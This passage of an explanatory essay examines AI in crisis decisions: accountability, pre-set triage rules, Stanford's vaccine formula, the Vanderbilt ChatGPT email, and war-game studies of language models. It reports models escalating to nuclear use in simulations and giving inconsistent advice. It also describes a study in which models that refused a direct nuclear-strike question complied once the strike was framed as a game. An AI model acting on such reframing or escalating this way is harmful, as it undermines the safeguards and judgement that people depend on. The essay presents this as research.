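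This argument is about standing, or who has the right to decide. A passer-by with excellent medical judgement has no right to consent to surgery on a stranger's behalf, and more medical knowledge would not give him one. A society could perhaps grant software an official role of this kind, but that would be a political decision about institutions, and greater accuracy alone would not give software that role.

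However, if the machine's choices would save more lives, many patients might prefer them to the worse choices of an accountable manager. A right to a human decision may be worth something, but hardly an unlimited number of deaths, and the argument for that right doesn't establish how many would be too many.

This demand also does not clearly require a person to choose on the night. The hospital's board could meet it by studying a system, adopting it openly and answering for what it does, if the board understood the system well enough to give real reasons. A manager who can say only that moving got the higher score has not justified the decision. Legal liability is a separate question.

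### Setting the weight beforehand

People can choose a weight before a crisis and let a machine apply it. Emergency medicine has long used paper rules similarly. START, a triage method developed by emergency services in California in the 1980s, lets crews sort casualties in about a minute each. People who can walk wait. Those who breathe very fast, have poor circulation or cannot follow simple commands get treatment first. If a casualty does not breathe after a rescuer opens the airway, the crew marks that person as dead or beyond help and moves on.

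In an ordinary emergency, the same crew would try to resuscitate that last casualty. The protocol's designers made the moral choice to use scarce minutes where they are likely to save more people, so that a paramedic wouldn't have to make it at the roadside. The hospital could likewise decide in spring that deaths caused by a move count double. It would have time to consult patients, and the decision wouldn't depend on which manager was on duty.

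Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the national operations centre in the Emirates, told a panel reported in Khaleej Times that response teams often had only 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones. He stressed that people made the decisions. But nobody can work out the relative importance of different lives in 90 seconds, so they must have relied largely on priorities set before the attack.

The panel also heard about operators who delayed an interception because civilians were below. The newspaper says no machine could fully put that decision in context. Anyone writing a rule in advance would also have to compare the danger to people underneath with the danger to people at the missile's target, which is much harder than banning interceptions above populated areas.

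Setting the weight in advance leaves open whose weight it should be, since patients who took no part in the consultation may reject it. Someone also has to interpret the rule. If a patient dies in an ambulance trapped by floodwater, his death counts once or twice depending on whether it is attributed to the move or the flood. Whoever classifies the death, whether a manager or the software, holds part of the sensemaking authority.

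Finally, someone must recognise when the rule no longer fits. START is meant for incidents where casualties outnumber the people who can treat them, and someone has to judge when that is the case. SAPEA recommends setting broader limits of this kind through a "moral operational design domain", which specifies in advance where a team of people and AI may and may not operate. During a crisis, a person or a system still has to notice when events have moved outside that domain.

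### How Stanford ranked its staff

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, the university's hospitals and medical school, used a rule set in advance to allocate its first wave of about 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) reported that only seven doses went to its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors in training. Many of them treated COVID-19 patients, while some senior faculty who had priority were working from home.

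The ranking had come from a formula that gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, based on factors that included age and public health guidelines, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). People wrote every rule the computer followed. The formula did not use machine learning, as Ross and Brodwin (2020) stress in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*.

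Stanford's vaccine allocation rules favoured staff older than 65 or younger than 25, and most residents are between those ages. The rules also considered where staff worked, but residents rotate between units. NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) describes an email in which a chief resident suggested that residents had scored low partly because they had no assigned location.

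The pandemic had changed how risky some jobs were. Ross and Brodwin give the example of a 68-year-old senior clinician who normally sees patients in the hospital but now sees them by video. His age and usual duties suggest high risk, but he has almost no contact with the virus. The formula appears to have missed this kind of change, so handwritten rules, like trained models, can fail in new circumstances.

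The goal was also open to dispute. A list meant to prevent deaths puts older staff first, while one meant to prevent infections favours staff who spend their days with infected patients. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, told The Stanford Daily that giving more weight to direct care of COVID-19 patients might come at the expense of other aims, such as fairness to the communities the virus hit hardest. Sharif Vakili, a resident, questioned the list itself, writing that an outpatient eye doctor ran no greater risk than a supermarket cashier. Changing the formula's weights could not have met his objection, because the formula could rank only Stanford's staff.

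But the result may have come more from a mistake than from a considered moral view. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula put most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses. The leaders had not recognised that age would keep almost all of them out of the first 5,000. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that a trial run with a few details about each employee would have revealed the problem very quickly.

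The chief residents were less forgiving. They wrote that the leadership knew of the error on the Tuesday, three days before vaccination began, and chose not to revise the plan. Sehgal declined to say whether that was true. He told the student newspaper that the initial lists were meant only for review, but they went out and staff took them as final.

After a protest on 18 December, Stanford apologised, dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. More than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine by the following Monday night. Department heads knew who was working on the wards, which the formula did not capture. They may also have had favourites, and nobody has shown that their lists prevented more illness. But under the new method, residents could question the people who interpreted "highest risk".

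### Meaning making and blame

Stanford first said that the algorithm had made a mistake. A neurology resident rejected this in an email that NHPR quoted, writing that "algorithms are made by people" and that those who approved the decisions were responsible. Both sides knew roughly what had happened but disagreed about how to understand it.

Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and colleagues call this part of leadership meaning making in *The Politics of Crisis Management* (2005). Leaders have to tell the public and those affected what has happened, why it happened and what they are doing about it. This differs from sensemaking because a leader may understand a crisis and still fail to persuade anyone. Victims, opponents and journalists offer rival accounts, and people judge the leader as well as what the leader says.

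In his situational crisis communication theory, the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs argues that the reputational damage from a crisis depends largely on how responsible people think the organisation is. He sorts crises into three groups. People assign the organisation little responsibility for a victim crisis, such as a natural disaster, somewhat more for an accident, such as an equipment failure, and the most for a preventable crisis, such as one caused by human error or misconduct. They also blame an organisation more if it has had similar crises before or already had a poor reputation.

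Coombs advises organisations to first tell people how to protect themselves and show concern, then choose a response that fits how much people blame them. If people hold an organisation largely responsible, it should apologise or offer compensation, but after an accident, playing down its role may be enough.

Software could classify a crisis, scan public comments, estimate how much blame is coming and draft a suitable statement, and it will probably get better at these tasks. But people may disagree about what kind of crisis it is. "The algorithm made a mistake" suggests an equipment failure, while "managers approved the list" suggests a preventable error. An organisation's own statement can change which view prevails, so its software can't simply infer the classification from public opinion.

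A system told to minimise blame might even correctly predict that blaming a computer would work. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024), a survey experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, people blamed government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. Officials could use this to avoid answering for what they had approved. Stanford's residents reacted the opposite way, perhaps because they had lost out themselves and knew that people had reviewed the results. The survey used short written scenarios in one country, so there could be other reasons for the difference. A forecast of blame cannot settle the ethical question of whether blaming the computer would be honest.

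### The Vanderbilt condolence email

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. On 16 February an office at Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed its own community about the importance of caring for one another. Two deans and a graduate student signed the message. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) quotes small print at the bottom of the email that credited a "paraphrase" from ChatGPT.

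A careful editor or a better model could have corrected some of the email's faults. *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), in the student newspaper The Vanderbilt Hustler, noted that the email referred to "recent Michigan shootings" although there had been only one, and that it mentioned Peabody just once.

The students' main complaint was instead that the message lacked personal thought. Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, objected to having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". Samuel Lu, a second-year student, said it was hard to take a message seriously when the sender had not put genuine thoughts and feelings into words. Nicole Joseph, one of the deans, apologised the next day. She and her colleague Hasina Mohyuddin stepped back from their roles on 18 February and returned on 11 April,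 according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans Nicole Joseph, Hasina Mohyuddin reinstated after utilizing ChatGPT* (2023).

People kept the final say in this case, since they signed and sent the email. It skipped the college's normal screening, but an extra approval would not have answered Lu. A condolence message is partly evidence that the sender has stopped to think about someone's loss. If a machine writes the message, the reader loses some of that evidence, however well written it is.

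It is unclear how much of the anger was about ChatGPT. Jackson Davis, another student, thought that university statements were empty anyway and this one only made that obvious. ChatGPT was also less than three months old at the time, and people may be less shocked by its use now.

### How people judge AI messages and decisions

Experiments give some support to the students' reaction. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. In one scenario, participants read an apology from someone whose suggestions had drawn criticism at work, and some saw a note that AI had helped write it. If the finding is right, an AI-assisted apology should earn its sender less credit. The messages were between individuals, though, and institutions may face different expectations.

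Ayman Alhammad, Christopher Etheridge and Cameron Piercy tested a company's statement. They told 447 journalism and communication students about a fictional chocolate maker whose bars had made people ill after an employee tampered with them. Each student read a press release under the name of either a human spokesperson or an AI system. Dolan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*, gives the average ratings on seven-point scales:

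| What students rated | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the author | 4.40 | 4.11 |
| Credibility of the message | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Reputation of the company | 4.84 | 4.49 |

The gaps are small but statistically significant. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* reports that Alhammad wrote all the releases himself, so the gaps came from who was named as the author, not from any weakness in AI writing. Better AI writing would therefore not close them, although a change in public attitudes might. Piercy's explanation was that the public "can't hang responsibility on a machine".

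It made no significant difference whether the release was apologetic, sympathetic or purely informative. This is hard to reconcile with Coombs's theory, which suggests that a company should get some benefit from choosing the right response. Tone did matter in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (2025), an experiment with 464 people. Apologies attributed to AI seemed less sincere than those attributed to a person and provoked more negative emotions, but warm wording softened the effect.

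An experiment prompted by the Vanderbilt case had more favourable results. Elizabeth Ray and her colleagues had 323 undergraduates read about a shooting or a data breach, and then a response with or without an AI label. Florida State University's *SCOM Assistant Professor Publishes Article on AI-Scripted Responses to Crises* reports that, to the team's surprise, participants did not necessarily mind an AI response. Ray (2024) is more guarded in her summary of *Generating Credibility in a Crisis*, writing that young adults remain suspicious of such messages but that a label may make them more willing to accept one.

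These results may be compatible because the experiments compared different things. The chocolate study compared an AI author with a named person, while Ray compared a labelled message with an unlabelled one, whose readers might have suspected AI anyway. Disclosure could help in the second case even if a human author would have been better still. Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes research in Britain and the United States which also found that trust increased when messages made AI use clear, especially if they emphasised human oversight.

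The source of a warning matters, even though warnings call for action more than sympathy. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted government warnings more than AI ones and trusted warnings even more when both sources agreed. When the sources conflicted, participants tended to follow whichever gave the higher level of warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. In an emergency, people may therefore act on an AI warning they would otherwise trust less because they fear making a mistake.

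Outside crises, some people are happy to let a machine decide. The University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots* reports that people preferred AI for decisions about redistribution. They rated the decisions mainly by their own material interests and ideas of fairness, and reacted very badly to any that fitted no established fairness principle. Stanford's residents might likewise have accepted a formula that put them near the front. But a popular system can still leave the people it harms with nobody to question, and its popularity doesn't show that they have given up their claim to an answer.

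## How well do AI systems judge a crisis on their own?

Researchers have tested how AI systems judge crises without human help. Some tests have an answer that anyone can check, such as whether a photograph shows a collapsed building or what an opponent did next. Other tests are about what a government should do in a confrontation, where experts disagree. There, researchers can measure only what a system tends to choose and whether it chooses the same thing when asked again.

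Much of this work simulates wars, including nuclear ones. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use chatbots for advice, which shapes their discussions.

### The war games of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, describe a simulation in which five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted for invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, and launch cyberattacks or nuclear strikes. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful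 actions were more common than escalation and that the violent ones were rare outliers.

In the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Players read a briefing, recommended a response to the president and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers designed the scenario so that no choice, including doing nothing, was best. Payne (2026), summarising the study in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

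These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with experts is still valuable because the larger nuclear studies of 2026 have no human players. Those studies can compare how much different models escalate, but they can't show whether a model escalates more than a person would.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games. The scenarios included a threatened alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. Twelve games had a deadline.

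On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its own judgement, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Neither side saw the other's move before choosing its own.

The models picked their actions from a menu of 30, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions in words, not the scores Payne gave the actions to measure escalation. Surrender scored −95 and a return to the starting position scored 0. Nuclear threats and displays began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) at 450, and threats of a strategic nuclear attack at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

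At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
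| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight items on the menu were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side reduced its escalation only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. The median of its highest scores rose from 175 to 900. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

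### What the rules rewarded

Some of the escalation came from the game itself. Payne included random accidents to represent miscommunication or technical failure. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict. The post counts 46 accidents over the 21 games. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both of them GPT-5.2's. Payne likewise reports that GPT-5.2 had chosen actions scoring 950 and 725 in those games, and that only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. The 14% in the table therefore overstates what GPT-5.2 was willing to do.

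The widely reported 95% figure also counts games, so a long game is included even if it had only one tactical strike. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model used tactical strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

The scoring might explain why no model made a concession, which the accidents can't. Each action had a score for severity, and on each turn the side with the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A large enough lead in territory won the game. If one side launched a conventional offensive, scored at 80, and the other replied with tactical nuclear weapons, scored at 450, the second side would gain ground. A model that kept escalating may have been playing to win. Making a concession in this game usually brought a side closer to defeat, whereas a real leader can make one and keep the country safe.

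*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the goal matters. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. When the AI players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. Giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons did not change this. But when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, both the crisis and the use of nuclear weapons escalated.

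League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goal and the type of move separately. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a rival explanation, that models learn from texts with a lot of coercion and deterrence theory and comparatively little about de-escalation.

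The rules cannot explain everything, because Payne's three models behaved very differently under the same rules. If the goal turns out to drive escalation, that would not reassure governments much, because they usually have an objective in a crisis and would probably include it when asking a model for advice.

### Asking the same question five times

The largest test of consistency is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and uses 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by two international relations experts. Half the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added or removed sentences that raised the pressure. They ran every version five times,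 shuffling the order of the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its responses, but nuclear threats were much more common. The share of responses recommending either one ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. These low figures are hard to compare with Payne's because each model here answered a single question, with no opponent to beat or territory to win.

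Jensen and colleagues did not mark answers right or wrong, since experts disagree, but they checked whether a model answered consistently. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. This test is strict, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would match on all five runs only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The researchers also used a setting that allows some randomness in each answer, which an organisation could reduce.

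But some of the disagreements were serious. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. An official who asked DeepSeek once might get a nuclear threat while a colleague who asked the same question got something much milder, and neither would know the other answer existed. Asking the same question several times is an easy way to check for such disagreements.

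However, consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, giving five matching answers for 72% of prompts. It was also the most likely both to recommend no escalation and to recommend nuclear use. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak many times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives consistent but wrong readings.

The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. This may be partly reasonable, because real states have different nuclear policies. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Telling the models that the state's survival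 was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option had less effect. It significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three of the models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

### When the wording changes

An adviser is hard to rely on if its moral judgement depends on how a question is phrased. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let older models answer in their own words about a crisis over Taiwan. According to Jensen and colleagues, rewording the prompt changed the models' decisions, and so did running the same prompt again.

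A later experiment comes closer to a moral dilemma. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet was especially likely to refuse. Touchent then presented the decision as a move in an academic game about a resource called "oranium", and all nine models took part. Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the opponent and won the game. Launching was therefore the mathematically correct move, although most people would consider it monstrous in real life.

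An organisation can't assume that a model which refuses a plainly worded question about a strike will also refuse when a planner describes the same strike as an exercise. Treating a game as a game is not necessarily a fault, since people do the same with board games. The language a model reasons in can matter too. Jensen and colleagues report Touchent's finding that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

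### Sorting reports after a disaster

Many questions in disaster work have answers that researchers can check. In *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system on five of them in sequence: whether a social media post is informative about the disaster, what kind of need or response it concerns, and how severe the damage is in the post, in a satellite image and in a drone image. Separate classifiers gave each possible answer a confidence score, and a decision-making agent, trained by trial and error, used those scores to choose.

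The researchers compared this agent with 61 people who had experience of disasters. Thirty were volunteers, 19 were victims, and 12 were people involved in managing rescue or relief, whom the researchers call stakeholders. The researchers found the participants through social media and personal contacts, and 52 were Indian. All 61 worked in a web application without any help from AI.

| Who decided | Correct decisions | Requests for more data |
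|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | 65% | 12% |
| Volunteers | 61% | 12% |
| Victims | 66% | 10% |
| All 61 people | 63% | 10% |
| Trained AI agent | 88% | 0% |

Dcruz and colleagues describe the agent as 38.93% more accurate than the people. That is a relative figure: the agent scored 88% and the people 63.34%, a gap of about 25 percentage points. They also claim 60.94% greater stability, but this compares the agent with a simpler AI system, not with people. The simpler system always took the classifier's top answer and was right 82% of the time. The standard deviation of the accuracy score, a measure of how much it varied, was 0.38 for the simpler system and 0.15 for the agent.

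The reported number of perfect runs is inconsistent with the agent's other results. A correct decision earned 1 point, a wrong one subtracted 5 and ended the scenario, and a perfect run scored 5. According to the paper, the agent had a perfect score in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios but an average score of 1.4. With that many perfect runs, the average would be about 4.6 even if every other run had scored −5, the stated minimum. The average of 1.4 fits the 88% figure much better. If each decision independently had an 88% chance of being right, the agent would get all five right in only about 53% of scenarios and average about 1.1 points.

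The comparison with people has a more basic problem. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label in the dataset, and the researchers had merged some of those labels. They counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images, but as "no damage" for buildings in drone images. Someone who treated minor damage the same way in both would be marked wrong on one of them. The classifiers had learned these conventions from thousands of labelled examples, while the people had only a short training section.

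The test also omitted most of what a crisis manager has to work out. The system drew each item at random, so a post about a flood might come before a satellite picture of a different disaster. The items did not form a single account that somebody could get wrong and then revise. The experiment shows that AI can sort large numbers of reports into fixed categories, probably more consistently than unaided people can. This is useful when thousands of posts arrive overnight, but somebody has to choose the categories first.

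### Forecasting an opponent

Prediction is part of sensemaking, and Payne's games offer a limited test of it because each forecast could be checked against the opponent's actual move. In the open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the escalation scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The errors were larger when a model expected too little aggression, averaging between 135 and 179 points.

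Some of the worst mistakes followed a long period of calm. In one game, Claude was close to winning on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude judged that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In Klein's terms, Claude fitted its opponent's restraint into a frame in which the opponent was weakening. A commander might well have made the same mistake.

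Another of Payne's examples is less convincing. Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. That was close to what GPT-5.2 chose, a "final nuclear warning", and the all-out war that followed was one of the two accidents. Payne nevertheless treats the war as a failure to act on a danger Gemini had already identified.

All these forecasts concern other language models in an invented world. A model that can predict GPT-5.2's next move may be much worse at predicting what a frightened government will do or how a river will behave.

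### Wrong frames and missing information

A model can also misjudge a situation by repeating history. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games with AI players, and France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. A player responding to the game would sometimes have had reason not to invade. This evidence is anecdotal because League and Dawson give no details about the models or the number of games. They suggest starting from the exact historical record and changing it step by step to see when a model stops following history.

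The same method could test whether a system notices a false frame. Researchers could give it the floodgate forecast, then the normal upstream reading, then the farmer's call, and record when it first suggested that the river might be blocked. They could check the answer to this question, unlike the answer to whether to flood the campsite.

These models can express uncertainty without acting on it. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. In another, GPT-5.2 observed that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations, and six turns later it chose a nuclear campaign. Payne's instructions asked the models to assess their own abilities, so these remarks may show only that the models can produce plausible self-criticism on request. A duty officer should not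 assume that a recommendation is cautious just because the model expressed uncertainty before making it.

An uncertain adviser should also be able to ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues' menus had no such option, but the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" added and let the models write their own recommendation. The models chose that option in 40 of 136 responses, mostly to combine existing options or attach conditions, such as cooperating on arms control only if the other side did too. A fixed menu can therefore exclude advice that a model would otherwise give.

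The disaster experiment did let the agent request more data, with a 1-point penalty for each request. The agent asked about 20% of the time early in its training and had stopped by the end. Dcruz and colleagues count this as efficiency. But under their scoring, an agent that was only 50% sure of an answer would lose 2 points on average by giving it, so it could sometimes have done better by asking. Each request also replaced the report with a random new one instead of adding information about the same report. In a real emergency, the engineer has to find out what is wrong with the river she is dealing with and can't switch to an easier one.

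## Do people with the final say correct the machine's errors?

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer who can override it corrects 60% of its errors but also wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. In 100 cases, the AI makes 5 errors and she corrects 3 of them, but she adds 4.75 by overriding correct outputs (5% of 95). The total rises from 5 to 6.75, so her organisation would make fewer errors without her review, even though she corrects most of the AI's mistakes.

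Correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds up. The same reviewer becomes useful if the AI is less accurate:

| AI errors per 100 cases | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.95 | 5.35 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

When the AI is wrong in about 7.7% of cases, the person with the final say does as much good as harm by overriding it. If the AI's error rate falls below that and she does not improve, her overrides do more harm than good.

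### When an override right helps

The sums change if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, or if checking takes time. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Let *M* be the harm from a machine error that nobody corrects, *W* the harm from a wrong override, and *D* the average harm from the delay that each review causes. The right to override reduces harm when:

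*e* × *c* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W* + *D*

If both mistakes are equally harmful and checking has no downside, *c*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one, but the reviewer above is only 12 times as likely.

If an uncorrected machine error does twice the harm of a wrong override, the person with the final say prevents 3 × 2 = 6 units of harm in 100 cases and causes 4.75, so her overrides help. But her review delays every case, including those she doesn't override. If each delay does 0.02 units of harm, 100 reviews add 2 units, and the right to override again does more harm than good.

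She can do better by reviewing fewer cases. If a warning sign, such as two gauges that disagree, picks out 20 cases containing 4 of the 5 errors, she removes 2.4 errors and adds 0.8, which leaves a total of 3.4.

The formula applies only where someone can eventually tell whether an output was right, so we can't use it to decide how much danger to impose on a campsite. It also counts an error as corrected only if the reviewer finds a better answer, so an engineer who rejects a flood forecast still has to discover the tree under the bridge. If software has hidden the relevant evidence, as in the electricity company example, *c* may be close to zero however careful the manager is.

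Automation bias lowers *c*, and unwarranted distrust of the machine raises *f*. Experiments give some idea of how large both numbers are.

### Trauma staff with two minutes per patient

The trauma-care experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues comes closer to a crisis than most, because it tested experts under a time limit. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency doctors and other hospital staff judged the cases of 12 injured children, which the researchers had adapted from hospital records and chosen because they were borderline. For each case, participants heard a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish answering questions such as whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

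Each participant saw three cases without AI and three with a display that collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. The other six had this display plus recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI, which gave each participant 12 recommendations, 3 of them deliberately wrong.

Participants were right about 55% of the time without AI and 64–68% of the time with recommendations. The odds of a correct decision were 80% higher with recommendations than without AI. With the summary display alone, they were an estimated 26% higher, which could easily have been chance. The difference between the two AI designs was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that recommendations work better than summaries. Neither design slowed participants down.

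But the participants would have done better still by following the AI. They often finished before a recommendation appeared, so this comparison covers only the 274 decisions where one came in time. The recommendation was correct in 203 of these, and participants still answered wrongly in 69 of them. It was wrong in the other 71, and participants answered correctly in 36. Following every recommendation would have given the right answer in 203 of the 274 decisions, or 74%, while the participants were right in 168, or 61%. The researchers chose how accurate the AI would be, so a real system might not have this advantage.

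It is also unclear how much the advice itself helped. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations, and only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations often prompted participants to reconsider. One emergency doctor said that even a wrong recommendation "forces me to stop and think". Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether, and others worried about the legal consequences of doing so in practice.

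All the participants worked alone at a computer on questions the researchers had already chosen, and none of them had to work out what sort of emergency it was.

### Better decisions that take longer

Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026) write in *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training* that "randomized studies" of supervised AI in emergency scenarios found higher accuracy and lower physiological stress but longer decision times. They cite only one such study, a 2025 trial by Ebnali Harari and colleagues, and their own experiment did not use AI. They also mention that the AI once gave a potentially unsafe recommendation, which they take as a reason for human oversight.

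A larger trial found a similar trade-off outside emergencies. MedPath's *AI assisted physicians show enhanced clinical decision making in landmark study* describes 92 physicians who worked through five hypothetical cases. Those with a language model made better decisions, and the rate of potential mild-to-moderate harm was 3.7%, compared with 5.3% for the others, but they took about two minutes longer per case. That delay may matter little in an ordinary clinic, but the trauma staff had only about two minutes for the entire decision.

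The difference in speed may depend on how people use the system. The trauma display updated itself while participants listened, whereas chatbot users have to type questions and read the answers. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* describes a simulation in which 12 specialists in childhood diabetes managed a life-threatening complication with the help of a GPT-4 chatbot. It concludes that the AI was not ready to lead. However, every team had the chatbot, so the simulation did not compare them with teams working without one, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

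### The district that nobody put together

A decision-maker can also inherit errors from the people who prepare the evidence. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues studied this without AI in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (2022). They brought 24 people to The Hague, including 21 experienced crisis analysts and decision-makers, and divided them into three groups. Each group responded to an epidemic in an invented country, using altered data from the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak.

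The researchers had hidden the worst-hit district in each country by splitting its figures among the analysts. In one country, the district of Niprusxem had 310 cases over four months, more than any other district. An analyst with only the first month's figures saw 5. The group had to combine its files to find the total, as a real response team might have to do after receiving partial reports.

The analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps, tables or other summaries. Decision-makers then joined them for an hour to decide where to put a limited number of treatment centres. Afterwards, participants chose which further datasets to see, so that the researchers could check whether participants preferred information that supported their earlier decision.

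The analysts failed to correct the data even when they noticed a problem. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a preference for quick results over repairing the data. The decision-makers then relied on the biased summaries, and the mistake persisted partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief.

The decision-makers had the final say over where the beds went, but the analysts' summaries had already shaped how they understood the outbreak, and an hour of discussion did not change that. The experiment was small and exploratory, and it had no comparison group with complete data. AI might have helped if someone had given it all the files, since software could have merged them in seconds.

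### Earlier work on overtrust

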